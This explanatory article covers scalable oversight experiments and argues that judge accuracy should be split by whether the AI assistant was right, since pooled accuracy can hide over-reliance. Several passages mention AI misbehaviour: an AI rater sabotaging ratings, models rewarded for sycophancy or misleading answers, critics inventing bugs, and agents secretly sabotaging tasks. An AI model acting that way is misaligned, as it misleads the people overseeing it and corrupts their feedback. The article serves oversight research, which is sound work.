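# Reporting judge accuracy separately for right and wrong AI assistance in scalable oversight experiments

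## What oversight experiments measure, and what splitting the results adds

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research about supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer reliably check on their own. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give a model reliable labels, rewards or critiques, and to keep doing so as the model reaches and then passes roughly human level. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

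The problem comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. The method takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is usually faster and easier than writing one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. When raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards the model for producing answers that look correct, whether or not they are.

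Raters already struggle with some ordinary tasks. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI hired programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review model-written code in which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers spent around fifty minutes on a typical example and still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models did. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. The workers' ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. The volume of code adds to the difficulty. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more than people can thoroughly review. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that an AI reviewer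 reads every proposed code change inside OpenAI.

There are several reasons not to leave the judging to the AI. Jain and colleagues found that people were more accurate than the AI fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. They also argue that only people can say what people want in a new situation, and that a sufficiently capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, add that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. Most of these experiments therefore test a compromise in which a person makes the decision and an AI helps.

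### Experiments with an answer key

Researchers can measure whether AI assistance helps only if someone knows the right answer. In the situation that worries them nobody does, so they build a smaller version in which the experimenters know the answer but the participants don't. The best-known design is "sandwiching", which Bowman and colleagues describe, drawing on an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It needs a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model and may not consult the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or opening a medical text.

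In practice, researchers often replace the experts with an existing set of questions whose answers are known. Bowman and colleagues did this in their trial, using 100 specialist exam questions and 100 questions, each with a five-minute limit, about short stories of some 5,000 words. Somebody could check the answers to such questions, so success on them supports only an argument by analogy about questions nobody can check.

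The *judge* is the person whose final decision the experimenters score; papers on fact-checking usually say "rater". Some experiments use a weaker language model as the judge to save money and time. The *assistant* is the AI whose answer, evidence, argument or critique the judge sees. The *gold label* is the answer that the experimenters treat as true when they score both judge and assistant. The *unassisted baseline* is the accuracy of judges working on the same items without the assistant. Without that baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 80% means the assistant helped, since the judges might have reached 80% alone.

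Assistance comes in several formats:

- An AI labelling aid helps the judge sort items into categories, such as accurate and inaccurate sentences. The aid that Jain and colleagues built searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and proposes a label, and the experimenters can show judges all of this or only a part.
- A critique is a text in which a model points out errors in an answer, often one that another model wrote. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, attaches its comments to quoted stretches of code.
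- In a consultancy, one adviser argues to the judge for an answer that the experimenters have assigned to it, usually the correct one half the time. In *open* consultancy, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested, the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself.
- In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over scientific and technological claims for three turns each, with a limit of 100 words a turn.

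### A gain that hides a harm

The obvious way to score such an experiment is to compare the judges' accuracy over all items, or *pooled accuracy*, with and without the assistant. Bowman and colleagues report their main result this way, finding that participants with a chatbot beat their own unassisted accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Pooled accuracy is a sensible measure of whether judges made better decisions on this particular set of items, but it doesn't show what happened on the items where the assistant was wrong.

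Sophie Bridgers (2024) explained why that matters in the talk *Scalable Oversight*. Bridgers, a cognitive scientist by background, works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, where her team was building the fact-checking aid that Jain and colleagues later described. In this work, which she calls "rater assist", a model helps human raters spot flaws in AI output. The aim is for the team to rate better than either the person or an AI rater alone. In her team's basic experiment, people rated the factuality of model responses with and without the aid, and the researchers compared their accuracy.

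Bridgers then asked the audience to imagine a promising result in which accuracy goes up with assistance. The researchers split the data by whether the model was correct, and find that when it was incorrect, the raters did worse than they would have done on their own. Bridgers reads this as over-trust in the assistant. When the model was correct, the raters improved but still fell short of 100%, which she takes as a sign of some under-trust. This second reading is shakier, since a rater can also miss an item through haste or confusion. Her team wanted the improvement without the harm, and was trying out different displays to get it: with or without the model's verdict, with all the search results or only the cited evidence, or with reasoning for competing verdicts side by side.

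This was all a thought experiment, and Bridgers told her listeners that she had no concrete results yet. The harm did appear in the experiments that Jain and colleagues published the following year, with Bridgers as joint first author. When judges saw the aid's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together, they did much better than unassisted judges where the aid was right and significantly worse where it was wrong. These effects largely offset each other, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would have concluded that this kind of assistance did very little, when it had changed the judges' decisions a great deal in both directions.

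Pooled accuracy can hide overreliance on an AI assistant that is usually right but sometimes wrong. People soon stop listening to an assistant that is usually wrong, and they lose nothing by copying one that is always right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of oversight protocols, stresses how hard it is to give meaningful help to judges who know their AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Judges who adopt every verdict of such an assistant will have respectable pooled accuracy but catch none of its mistakes, though catching mistakes is a large part of why human judges are used.

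### The four accuracies

Splitting the results means grouping the items by whether the assistant's verdict matched the gold label, then computing the judges' accuracy in each group with and without assistance, which gives four numbers. Xu and colleagues publish all four for an experiment in which participants answered 122 questions that the assistant, GPT-5-mini, had answered with low confidence. The questions ranged from specialist knowledge to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. Unassisted participants saw only the question, while assisted participants also saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Each question received three responses in each condition.

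| Items | Judges without the assistant | Judges with the assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | gain when right, G = 17.4 points |
| Assistant wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | loss when wrong, L = −5.3 points |
| All items (pooled) | 28.4% | 38.3% | about 10 points up |

The *gain when right*, G, is assisted minus unassisted accuracy on the assistant-right items. The *loss when wrong*, L, is unassisted minus assisted accuracy on the assistant-wrong items, so it is positive when assistance hurts and negative when it helps. In this experiment L was slightly negative. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on the assistant-wrong items runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 12.7, so the data are consistent with a small harm as well as a moderate benefit. The evidence for a gain on the assistant-right items is much stronger,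 with an interval of 5.8 to 29.0 points. The pooled improvement therefore came mainly from judges adopting correct suggestions, which is also Xu and colleagues' interpretation.

Each row needs its own baseline. Suppose a paper gave the two assisted figures, 60.9% and 24.6%, but only the pooled baseline of 28.4%. The assistant would then seem to have lowered judges' accuracy by almost 4 points where it was wrong, although the proper comparison shows a rise of 5.3. It would also seem to have raised accuracy by more than 32 points where it was right, nearly double the true gain. The error arises because questions the model gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. Unassisted participants scored 24 points lower on the assistant-wrong items. The gap is smaller in Jain and colleagues' data, where unassisted judges scored 71.3% on the sentences that the aid got right and 61.5% on those it got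 wrong. Judges who saw only the aid's search results and selected evidence scored 79.3% and 64.0%, which makes G 8.0 points and L −2.5.

Judges may have followed bad advice even when L is negative. Xu and colleagues also counted how often participants took up a suggestion, and found that 61.0% did so when the model was wrong. They cite this figure and the lopsided benefit as evidence of over-reliance. Jain and colleagues use the term only when assistance pushes judges significantly below their unassisted accuracy on the assistant-wrong items, and by that test the participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment did not over-rely. Both usages are defensible. A judge who would have got a hard question wrong anyway can follow a wrong suggestion without losing accuracy, but the habit of following may still matter on easier questions. Readers therefore need to know which measure a paper used to interpret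 its claim that judges "over-relied".

Reader studies in radiology already split results this way. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read chest X-rays with sham AI results. They became more accurate where the AI was right, but on the four cancers the AI labeled normal, their miss rate rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the AI results were presented.

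### A wrong output and a wrong assistant

In an oversight experiment, "the AI was wrong" can mean that the output under review was wrong or that the assistant gave the judge wrong advice about it. The four accuracies depend on the second meaning.

If a model defends its own answer, its advice to accept that answer is wrong exactly when the answer is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much everyday oversight works this way, with a person deciding whether to accept what a single model has told them, and likens it to consultancy. Open consultancy is the closest match among the formats above, because the adviser also picks the answer it defends.

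When the assistant is a separate critic, its correctness can differ from that of the output it reviews. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open files only inside one permitted folder. The code checks only whether the file's path begins with the folder's name, so an attacker can get around it with another folder whose name begins the same way. CriticGPT's comment identifies this weakness, so the assistant is right about an output that is wrong. If the critic had missed the flaw, both would have been wrong. A critic can also invent a bug in sound code, and McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. In that case the output is right and the assistant is wrong, and a judge who trusts the critic rejects good work.

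The same holds for a labelling aid. If a Gemini sentence is false and the aid labels it inaccurate, the item counts as assistant-right. Sorting the sentences by whether they are true would also be useful, because it would show how often judges accept false sentences and how often they reject true ones. But the row for false sentences would combine those the aid labelled inaccurate with those it labelled accurate, and a harm confined to the second group could again be lost in the average.

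Sorting results by the assistant's correctness is harder in some formats than in others. A critique may describe a serious bug accurately but add a false claim about another line, and a debate always includes one adviser on the wrong side, so each format needs its own rule for what counts as assistant-right. The role experimenters give the AI also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares a critic that works more like a verifier than an advocate with a consultancy whose adviser isn't forced to argue for a falsehood. If that adviser misleads a judge, the error is the model's own. When experimenters instead assign the adviser a side, they decide how often it is wrong, typically half the time, so the judges' pooled accuracy depends on that choice as well as their skill.

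## How a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss

A little arithmetic shows how much the pooled figure depends on the assistant's accuracy. Let p be the share of items on which the assistant is right, which is simply its accuracy on the items in the experiment. The judges' pooled accuracy is then a weighted average of their accuracy on the two groups of items:

- Without the assistant, it equals p × (unassisted accuracy on assistant-right items) + (1 − p) × (unassisted accuracy on assistant-wrong items).
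- With the assistant, it equals p × (assisted accuracy on assistant-right items) + (1 − p) × (assisted accuracy on assistant-wrong items).

Now subtract the first line from the second. The difference on the assistant-right items is G. The difference on the assistant-wrong items is −L, because L counts a fall in accuracy as a positive number. This gives

change in pooled accuracy = p × G − (1 − p) × L

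The identity is exact when both conditions use the same items and give each item the same weight. In Xu and colleagues' data, the assistant was right on 46 of 122 questions, so p is 0.377. With G at 17.4 and L at −5.3, the formula gives a rise of 9.9 points, which matches the difference between their two pooled figures.

When G and L are both positive, some assistant accuracy makes them cancel out. Setting the change to zero gives p × G = (1 − p) × L, and solving for p gives the *break-even assistant accuracy*:

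p* = L / (G + L)

Pooled accuracy rises if the assistant is right more often than p* and falls if it is right less often. If G is positive and L is zero or negative, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, assistance raises pooled accuracy however accurate the assistant is. When L is positive, a more accurate assistant allows a pooled gain to hide a larger loss. If the assistant is right on 80% of items, judges can lose almost four points of accuracy on the items it gets wrong for every point they gain on the items it gets right, and pooled accuracy will still rise. If it is right on 95%, they can lose almost nineteen points.

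### A worked example

Suppose unassisted judges score 70% on both kinds of item. With the assistant, they score 90% where it is right and 40% where it is wrong. G is then 20 points and L is 30 points, so the break-even accuracy is 30 / (20 + 30), or 0.6.

| Assistant's accuracy (p) | From assistant-right items | From assistant-wrong items | Change in pooled accuracy | Assisted pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
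| 0.8 | +16 | −6 | +10 | 80% |
| 0.6 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.5 | +10 | −15 | −5 | 65% |

The judges behave the same way in every row, but a paper that gave only pooled accuracy would report that assistance helped, made no difference or did harm, depending on how often the assistant was right. The last row uses the assistant accuracy that experimenters usually set in consultancy.

For every 100 items in the top row, the assistant gets 20 wrong. Unassisted judges would answer 14 of those 20 correctly, but assisted judges would answer only 8 correctly. Errors on these items therefore double from 6 to 12, even though overall accuracy rises by ten points. Judges who copied all of the assistant's verdicts without reading anything would also have scored 80% overall.

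The same gain in overall accuracy can also come from opposite kinds of behaviour. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow half of its recommendations at random, so they are right 50% of the time. If a change to the display leads people to follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct, their accuracy rises to 60%. It also rises to 60% if a different change leads them to follow 90% of the recommendations and the 10% they reject are all correct. People reject all of the AI's wrong recommendations in the first case and none of them in the second.

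Schoeffer and colleagues also prove that, in a choice between two options, people who can't tell good advice from bad will on average become more accurate just by following more of it, provided the AI is right more than half the time. This follows from the pooling identity. If judges become ten points more likely to follow any piece of advice, their accuracy rises ten points where the advice is right and falls ten points where it is wrong. G equals L, so the break-even accuracy is 0.5. A display that only makes judges more compliant will therefore raise pooled accuracy for any assistant that is right more than half the time.

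### Advice on used-car prices

A recent experiment came close to this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged sixteen listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and three automotive experts supplied the gold labels. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on twelve of the sixteen, or 75%.

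They divided the participants equally among four displays. The simplest display showed only the model's overall verdict. The most detailed one added a verdict based only on the photographs, another based only on the car's specifications, and a short explanation of all three verdicts.

Participants in the study judged car prices and didn't supervise an AI, so it isn't an oversight experiment. It also had no unassisted condition. Both groups compared here had AI advice, so the differences below aren't G and L as defined earlier, but the same arithmetic applies if the plainest display is the baseline. Participants had only two options, so they could be correct only by following right advice or overriding wrong advice.

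| | Overall verdict only | Fullest display | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% | +9.6 points |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% | −8.4 points |
| All decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% | +5.1 points |

The overall score went up because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong: 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1. With the same gain and loss, the fullest display would have raised the overall score for any advice that was right more than about 47% of the time. The gain and the loss were nearly equal, roughly as one would expect if participants had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues draw the same conclusion and find no sign that the richer displays helped people tell right advice from wrong. Following Schoeffer and colleagues, they call this the "blind-adherence paradox".

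The evidence for the loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain, partly because each participant saw only four listings with wrong advice. The differences among the four displays were clear where the advice was right (p-value 0.0008) but not statistically detectable where it was wrong (p-value 0.218). The evidence for a loss is stronger when the displays are grouped by whether they included the separate verdicts. Participants who saw those verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't (p-value 0.040).

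That loss was concentrated in the listings where the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed. On these, seeing both verdicts made participants follow correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Although the loss was larger than the gain, accuracy on these listings still rose by 3.8 points, because the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had set the advice to be right just as often when the verdicts disagreed.

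Mishra and colleagues warn that the same shift towards the AI could lower accuracy if people were more reliable than the AI. Judges who already score 90% whether the AI is right or wrong can gain at most 10 points where it is right, but can lose up to 90 where it is wrong.

### The same pattern in oversight tasks

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on oversight tasks that has an unassisted baseline. In it, 416 people judged 3,957 items, and their tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by a model and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The human verdict on each item was the most common answer among three raters.

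The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet gave its three best answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rater to edit those and answer the rest. Unassisted raters scored 62.5% overall. The break-even accuracies below come from applying the formula to the published figures.

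| Assistance | Model's accuracy | G | L | Break-even accuracy | Change in pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, smaller questions | 63.4% | 11.5 points | 14.4 points | 55.6% | +2.0 points |
| Sonnet, three candidates | 65.3% | 7.3 points | 16.1 points | 68.8% | −0.8 points |

The last column shows a slight gain in pooled accuracy with Gemini's help and almost no change with Sonnet's. But on the items that the model got wrong, raters were right 36% to 37% of the time on their own, and only 21.8% of the time with Gemini's help and 20.6% with Sonnet's. The pooled figure rose with Gemini because its accuracy was far enough above its break-even accuracy. Sonnet was the more accurate model, but it fell just short of its own break-even accuracy.

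Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons in the table as observational, so other differences between the conditions may account for part of the change. They also sorted the items by the answer each model gave when working alone, which may differ from the advice a rater saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when they worked alone but not when they assisted. These problems make the exact sizes of G and L uncertain, but the losses are large and appear with both methods.

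An unchanged pooled figure can hide a loss too. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a study of how people anchor on AI advice, people working alone were right 61.9% of the time and the AI was right 60% of the time. With the AI's help, people in one condition scored 61%, which looks like no effect. But when the AI was wrong, assisted participants did significantly worse than people who worked alone. By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that users caught most of the AI's mistakes, and that the gains from correct recommendations outweighed the losses from over-reliance, which it defines as accepting a wrong recommendation on cases that unassisted reviewers got right.

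### Why the assistant-wrong items matter most

If the assistant is wrong on only 5% of items, those items make up only 5% of the pooled accuracy score. This weighting is reasonable when every error is equally harmful and the items in the experiment resemble the ones that judges will meet in practice. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions in oversight.

When a judge approves an error in RLHF, the approval also rewards the model, so the effects can extend well beyond that item. Jain and colleagues give misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of behaviour that unreliable feedback can reward. Shi and colleagues point out that if assistance leads people to reproduce a model's errors, feedback that humans have reviewed may still reward incorrect or unsafe behaviour. The share of such errors may not stay at 5%, because training would favour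 the mistakes that judges fail to notice.

In some of Shi and colleagues' results on agents' plans, unassisted raters judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 84.9% for raters with Gemini's help and 81.2% with Sonnet's. Accuracy on the safe plans went up. This splits the plans by whether they were safe, so it doesn't measure L directly, but a reviewer who becomes better at approving safe plans and worse at stopping unsafe ones is a poor safeguard even if average accuracy improves.

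The assistant-wrong items are also the only ones where a human judge can improve on the assistant. On items the assistant gets right, a developer could get the correct label by accepting its verdict without a judge. Assistance may make the judge more accurate on those items, but the developer gains nothing over using the assistant alone. The judge and assistant together are more accurate than the assistant alone only if the judge corrects more mistakes than he or she introduces by rejecting correct verdicts.

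Pooled accuracy becomes less sensitive to these corrections as assistants improve. Suppose the judges in the worked example stopped catching mistakes altogether, so their accuracy on the assistant-wrong items fell from 40% to zero. Their pooled accuracy would drop by 20 points if the assistant were right 50% of the time, by 8 points if it were right 80% of the time, and by only 2 points if it were right 95% of the time. At 95%, the judges would still score 85.5%, well above the 70% they managed alone, and a reader who saw only the pooled figures would think the assistance had helped.

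Schoeffer and colleagues show the same narrowing in general terms. When an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. If both figures are 90%, the range shrinks to between 80% and 100%. Oversight researchers expect to work with increasingly capable assistants, so they will learn less and less from pooled accuracy about whether judges are catching the assistants' errors.

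### When the assistant's accuracy changes

The pooling identity is exact for the experiment that supplied the numbers. Using it to predict results with a better or worse assistant is riskier, because the prediction assumes that G and L stay the same while p changes. The three rows of the worked example depend on that assumption, which might not hold for real judges for several reasons.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024), who found that people soon rely too much on highly accurate automation and too little on automation that is often wrong. Both G and L would then tend to grow as the assistant improves. Suppose the assistant in the worked example goes from 80% to 90% accuracy, and judges respond by catching only 10% of its mistakes instead of 40%. L rises from 30 points to 60. If G stays at 20, the pooled gain rises from 10 points to 12, even though the judges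 have become much worse at spotting errors. With the old L, the formula would have given a gain of 15 points.

The mistakes may also change. A better assistant has probably stopped making the obvious ones, and those that remain may be harder for a person to recognise. Both unassisted and assisted accuracy on the assistant-wrong items would then fall, so it is hard to say in advance whether L would grow or shrink.

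A better assistant can even make the final decisions worse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) mathematically models how a person combines an AI's evidence with their own. A perfectly rational person is never less accurate with the AI than without it. But the AI's evidence often overlaps with the person's, and people who don't account for the overlap, or who trust the AI too much or too little, can become less accurate when the AI becomes more capable. This result is theoretical, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does.

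Changing p by choosing different items raises a similar problem. The AI fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. A different kind of assistance helped people most on those 280 sentences than on the full set, so the researchers could not have estimated the effect of assistance on them by keeping G and L from the full set and changing only p.

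Even with the same assistant and the same kind of item, the numbers may change as judges gain experience. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, showing them search results and evidence stopped helping, and the displays that steered them more strongly towards a verdict became harmful. A break-even accuracy therefore applies only to the judges, level of experience, assistant and set of items in the experiment. Researchers need to test judges with a more accurate assistant to find out how they would perform with it.

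## Deciding when the assistant was right, and collecting the data

G and L depend on which items the researchers count as assistant-right. If the judge sees a verdict, the researchers can simply compare it with the gold label. Evidence, critiques and debates need their own rules, and two reasonable rules can give different results from the same data. Researchers should therefore choose their rule before they see any results.

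### Verdicts, evidence and candidate answers

A displayed verdict is right if it matches the gold label, but researchers have to decide what counts as a match. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, raters chose among five labels, and the researchers then merged "Unsupported", "Disputed" and "Doesn't require attribution" with "Inaccurate". They also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so an aid could have raised raters' scores just by making them more willing to give a definite answer. A wrong gold label puts an item in the wrong group, which is one reason Xu and colleagues had reviewers check the reliability of each dataset's labels before including the dataset.

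The comparison should use the verdict that the judge saw. Xu and colleagues sorted their questions by the most common of 20 answers that GPT-5-mini gave on its own, but they produced the judges' suggestions with a separate prompt, so the suggestion a judge saw may differ from the answer used to sort the question.

A chatbot's answer can change from one conversation to the next, which makes it harder to decide when the chatbot was right. For the first study in *Confirmation bias*, the researchers asked the model each question beforehand and classified the question by whether the recorded answer was right. They later read the 72 conversations in which participants had answered correctly although the recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the correct answer, so those participants may have succeeded by believing it.

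Classifying each conversation by what the model told the participant would fix this, but a chatbot's answers depend partly on the questions people ask it, so skilled questioners would move their own items out of the assistant-wrong group. Unassisted judges have no conversations to classify, so there would also be no matching baseline. The recorded answer is a safer basis for G and L, as long as the researchers also report how often the model changed its answer.

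Raters who saw only evidence had no verdict to follow, so Jain and colleagues classified their items by the verdict that the aid had reached but not shown. This let them compare all nine kinds of assistance on the same two groups of sentences. They acknowledge that the search results and quotations may be sound even when the hidden verdict is wrong. If the aid finds the right web page but misreads it, a rater who reads the page correctly seems to have resisted bad help, even though the evidence was good. This may partly explain why raters who saw only evidence did slightly better than unassisted raters on the assistant-wrong sentences.

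Conversely, a correct verdict can rest on an irrelevant quotation. To find out how often either happens, reviewers could mark whether the displayed evidence supports the gold label, contradicts it or leaves the question open. The researchers could then report accuracy by that mark as well as by the hidden verdict.

If the judge sees two candidate answers, the model's preferred answer may be wrong while the other one is right. Xu and colleagues used two rules to decide when the assistant was wrong. For their accuracy figures, they counted it as wrong whenever its most common answer was wrong. In their closer study of individual questions, they counted it as wrong only if neither candidate answer was correct.

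The choice affects what L means. On questions counted as assistant-wrong in the accuracy figures, participants who adopted a suggestion were still right 22.0% of the time, presumably because they had picked a correct second candidate. The L of −5.3 points from this experiment therefore combines resistance to bad advice with the use of good advice. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The results would be clearer if they were reported separately for questions where the first candidate was right, the second was right, and neither was right. On a question with only two options, two different candidates always include the right answer, so showing both is effectively a short debate.

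### Critiques

Because a critic can be right about a flawed answer and wrong about a sound one, critiques fall into four cases.

| | Valid critique | Invalid critique |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer | Identifies a real flaw | Misses the flaw, or objects only to things that are fine |
| Sound answer | Finds no serious fault | Invents a flaw |

The assistant is correct in the left column and wrong in the right column. Reporting the two kinds of invalid critique separately is useful because they push judges towards opposite errors.

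Sometimes a critique points to the right decision for the wrong reason. For example, a critic might object to a harmless line in a program that has a serious bug elsewhere. If the judge only has to accept or reject the program, this critique still leads to the correct decision, and the researchers could reasonably count the assistant as right. If the judge has to find the bug, or a developer will use the critique to repair the program, the objection itself has to be true for the assistant to count as right. When critiques mix true and false objections, reviewers can mark each objection separately and put these mixed critiques in their own group.

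Researchers also influence how many critiques fall into each case. Jain and colleagues point to a trade-off between comprehensiveness and hallucination, described by McAleese and colleagues, in which a critic that raises more points tends to catch more real flaws but also to report more flaws that don't exist.

### Consultancy and debate

In a consultancy with assigned sides, the assistant is right when it argues for the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the assistant on each side. The right and wrong groups therefore contain the same questions, so they are equally difficult and share one unassisted baseline.

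The drawback is that a model may argue for an assigned falsehood less convincingly than it would defend its own mistake. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants and 80% with AI consultants. The gap arose partly because the AI consultants argued much less convincingly for the wrong answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time.

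In open consultancy, the adviser's verdict is the answer it chooses. Kenton and colleagues tested this setup without new conversations by selecting the existing consultancies in which the assigned side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly.

A debate always has one adviser on the right side, so researchers can't sort debates by whether the assistance was right. They can instead sort them by whether the answer the model would give on its own is right. Kenton and colleagues call the debater who defends that answer the protagonist, and compare judges' accuracy when the protagonist is right and when it is wrong. This shows whether a debate helps judges overrule the model's mistakes, which matters if developers will train the model on the judges' decisions. But the judges in this experiment read ordinary debates, and the researchers worked out afterwards which debater was the protagonist,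 so the results can't show what happens when judges know which answer the model prefers. *Confirmation bias* raises the concern that this knowledge may bias judges enough to weaken an oversight method.

Researchers can also sort debates by what the judge believed beforehand. Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with "grounded" (correct) and "erroneous" general beliefs about each topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept a false claim about American policy on them in the 1970s. This split shows whether debate corrects people who start out wrong and whether it misleads people who start out right. It can't be used to calculate G or L, because it doesn't take the model's own answer into account.

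*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly separates judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, and also reports their accuracy when a consultant disagreed with their initial beliefs. Those cases differ from items where the assistant was wrong, because a consultant who contradicts a mistaken judge is right.

Sorting judges by their first answer to the question under debate can produce apparent corrections by chance. If people guess twice at random between two options, half of them on average will switch answers, whether their first answer was right or wrong. Sorting by a separately measured belief, such as the general beliefs Carro and colleagues used, reduces this problem. Researchers could also measure how often answers change by chance, using a control group that answers twice without reading a debate.

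### Why each group needs its own baseline

Xu and colleagues' four accuracies showed that the items an assistant gets wrong are often harder for people too. Low accuracy among assisted judges on those items therefore doesn't show that the assistance did harm unless unassisted judges do better on them.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, when consultants argued for the right answer, judges did about equally well whether the consultant had chosen its side or the researchers had assigned it. When consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges did worse if the consultant had chosen it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average, while assigned sides are unrelated to difficulty, rather than because models defend their own mistakes more persuasively. Measuring judges' unassisted accuracy on the questions consultants got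 wrong would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Researchers can't make a standard allowance for difficulty, because the pattern varies between tasks and can reverse. One of Xu and colleagues' datasets consists of transcripts in which an AI agent may have secretly sabotaged its task. Their published accuracies for its 64 test transcripts imply that the unassisted majority was right on 14 of the 27 that GPT-5-mini got wrong, but only 13 of the 37 that it got right. People recognised patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. A single pooled baseline for this dataset would make assistance look better than it was on the transcripts the model got wrong and worse than it was on the rest.

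The baseline and assisted conditions should also differ only in whether participants have the assistant. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. Their unassisted participants may therefore have had some AI help, in which case G and L measure the effect of the suggestions beyond that help.

### Separate groups, or the same judges twice

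Researchers can get the baseline from a separate group of people or from the same judges before they see the assistance. Jain and colleagues split their raters into ten non-overlapping groups, one for the baseline and nine for different kinds of assistance. This meant the assistance couldn't influence anyone's unassisted work, and the assisted raters saw it from the start, as they might in a real job.

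Separate assisted and unassisted groups need to work at about the same time. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters scored 75.1% on the full set of sentences in the first round of experiments and 82.7% in the last, when the pool had more practice. The researchers ran a new baseline in each main round. If they had kept using the first one, they would have credited the aid with an improvement that came from practice.

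Testing the same judges before and after assistance removes differences between people from the comparison. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debate group started at 41.3% accuracy and the consultancy group at 51.3%, so comparing only final scores would have missed a ten-point difference at the start. But the second answer also benefits from a second look at the question. Judges who see several debates may also carry over what they learned from one to the next. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant only one debate, so they needed 507 people for 507 final decisions.

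Collecting a judge's first answer also lets researchers measure things they can't measure by comparing separate groups. They can count how often assistance turned a wrong answer into a right one, and how often it did the reverse. They can also tell whether a judge followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway. That distinction is central to how Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define it as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's recommendation, given that it differed from the person's own answer. Reliance is undefined if the two agreed from the start.

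Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. When people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in studies that use this definition, the biggest losses came from accepting wrong advice, which would mean that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely overall from failing to recognise the cases where it is better or worse than oneself. To separate these two problems, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. In Guo and colleagues' example, 200 people predict whether each of 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first by themselves and then with an AI's recommendations.

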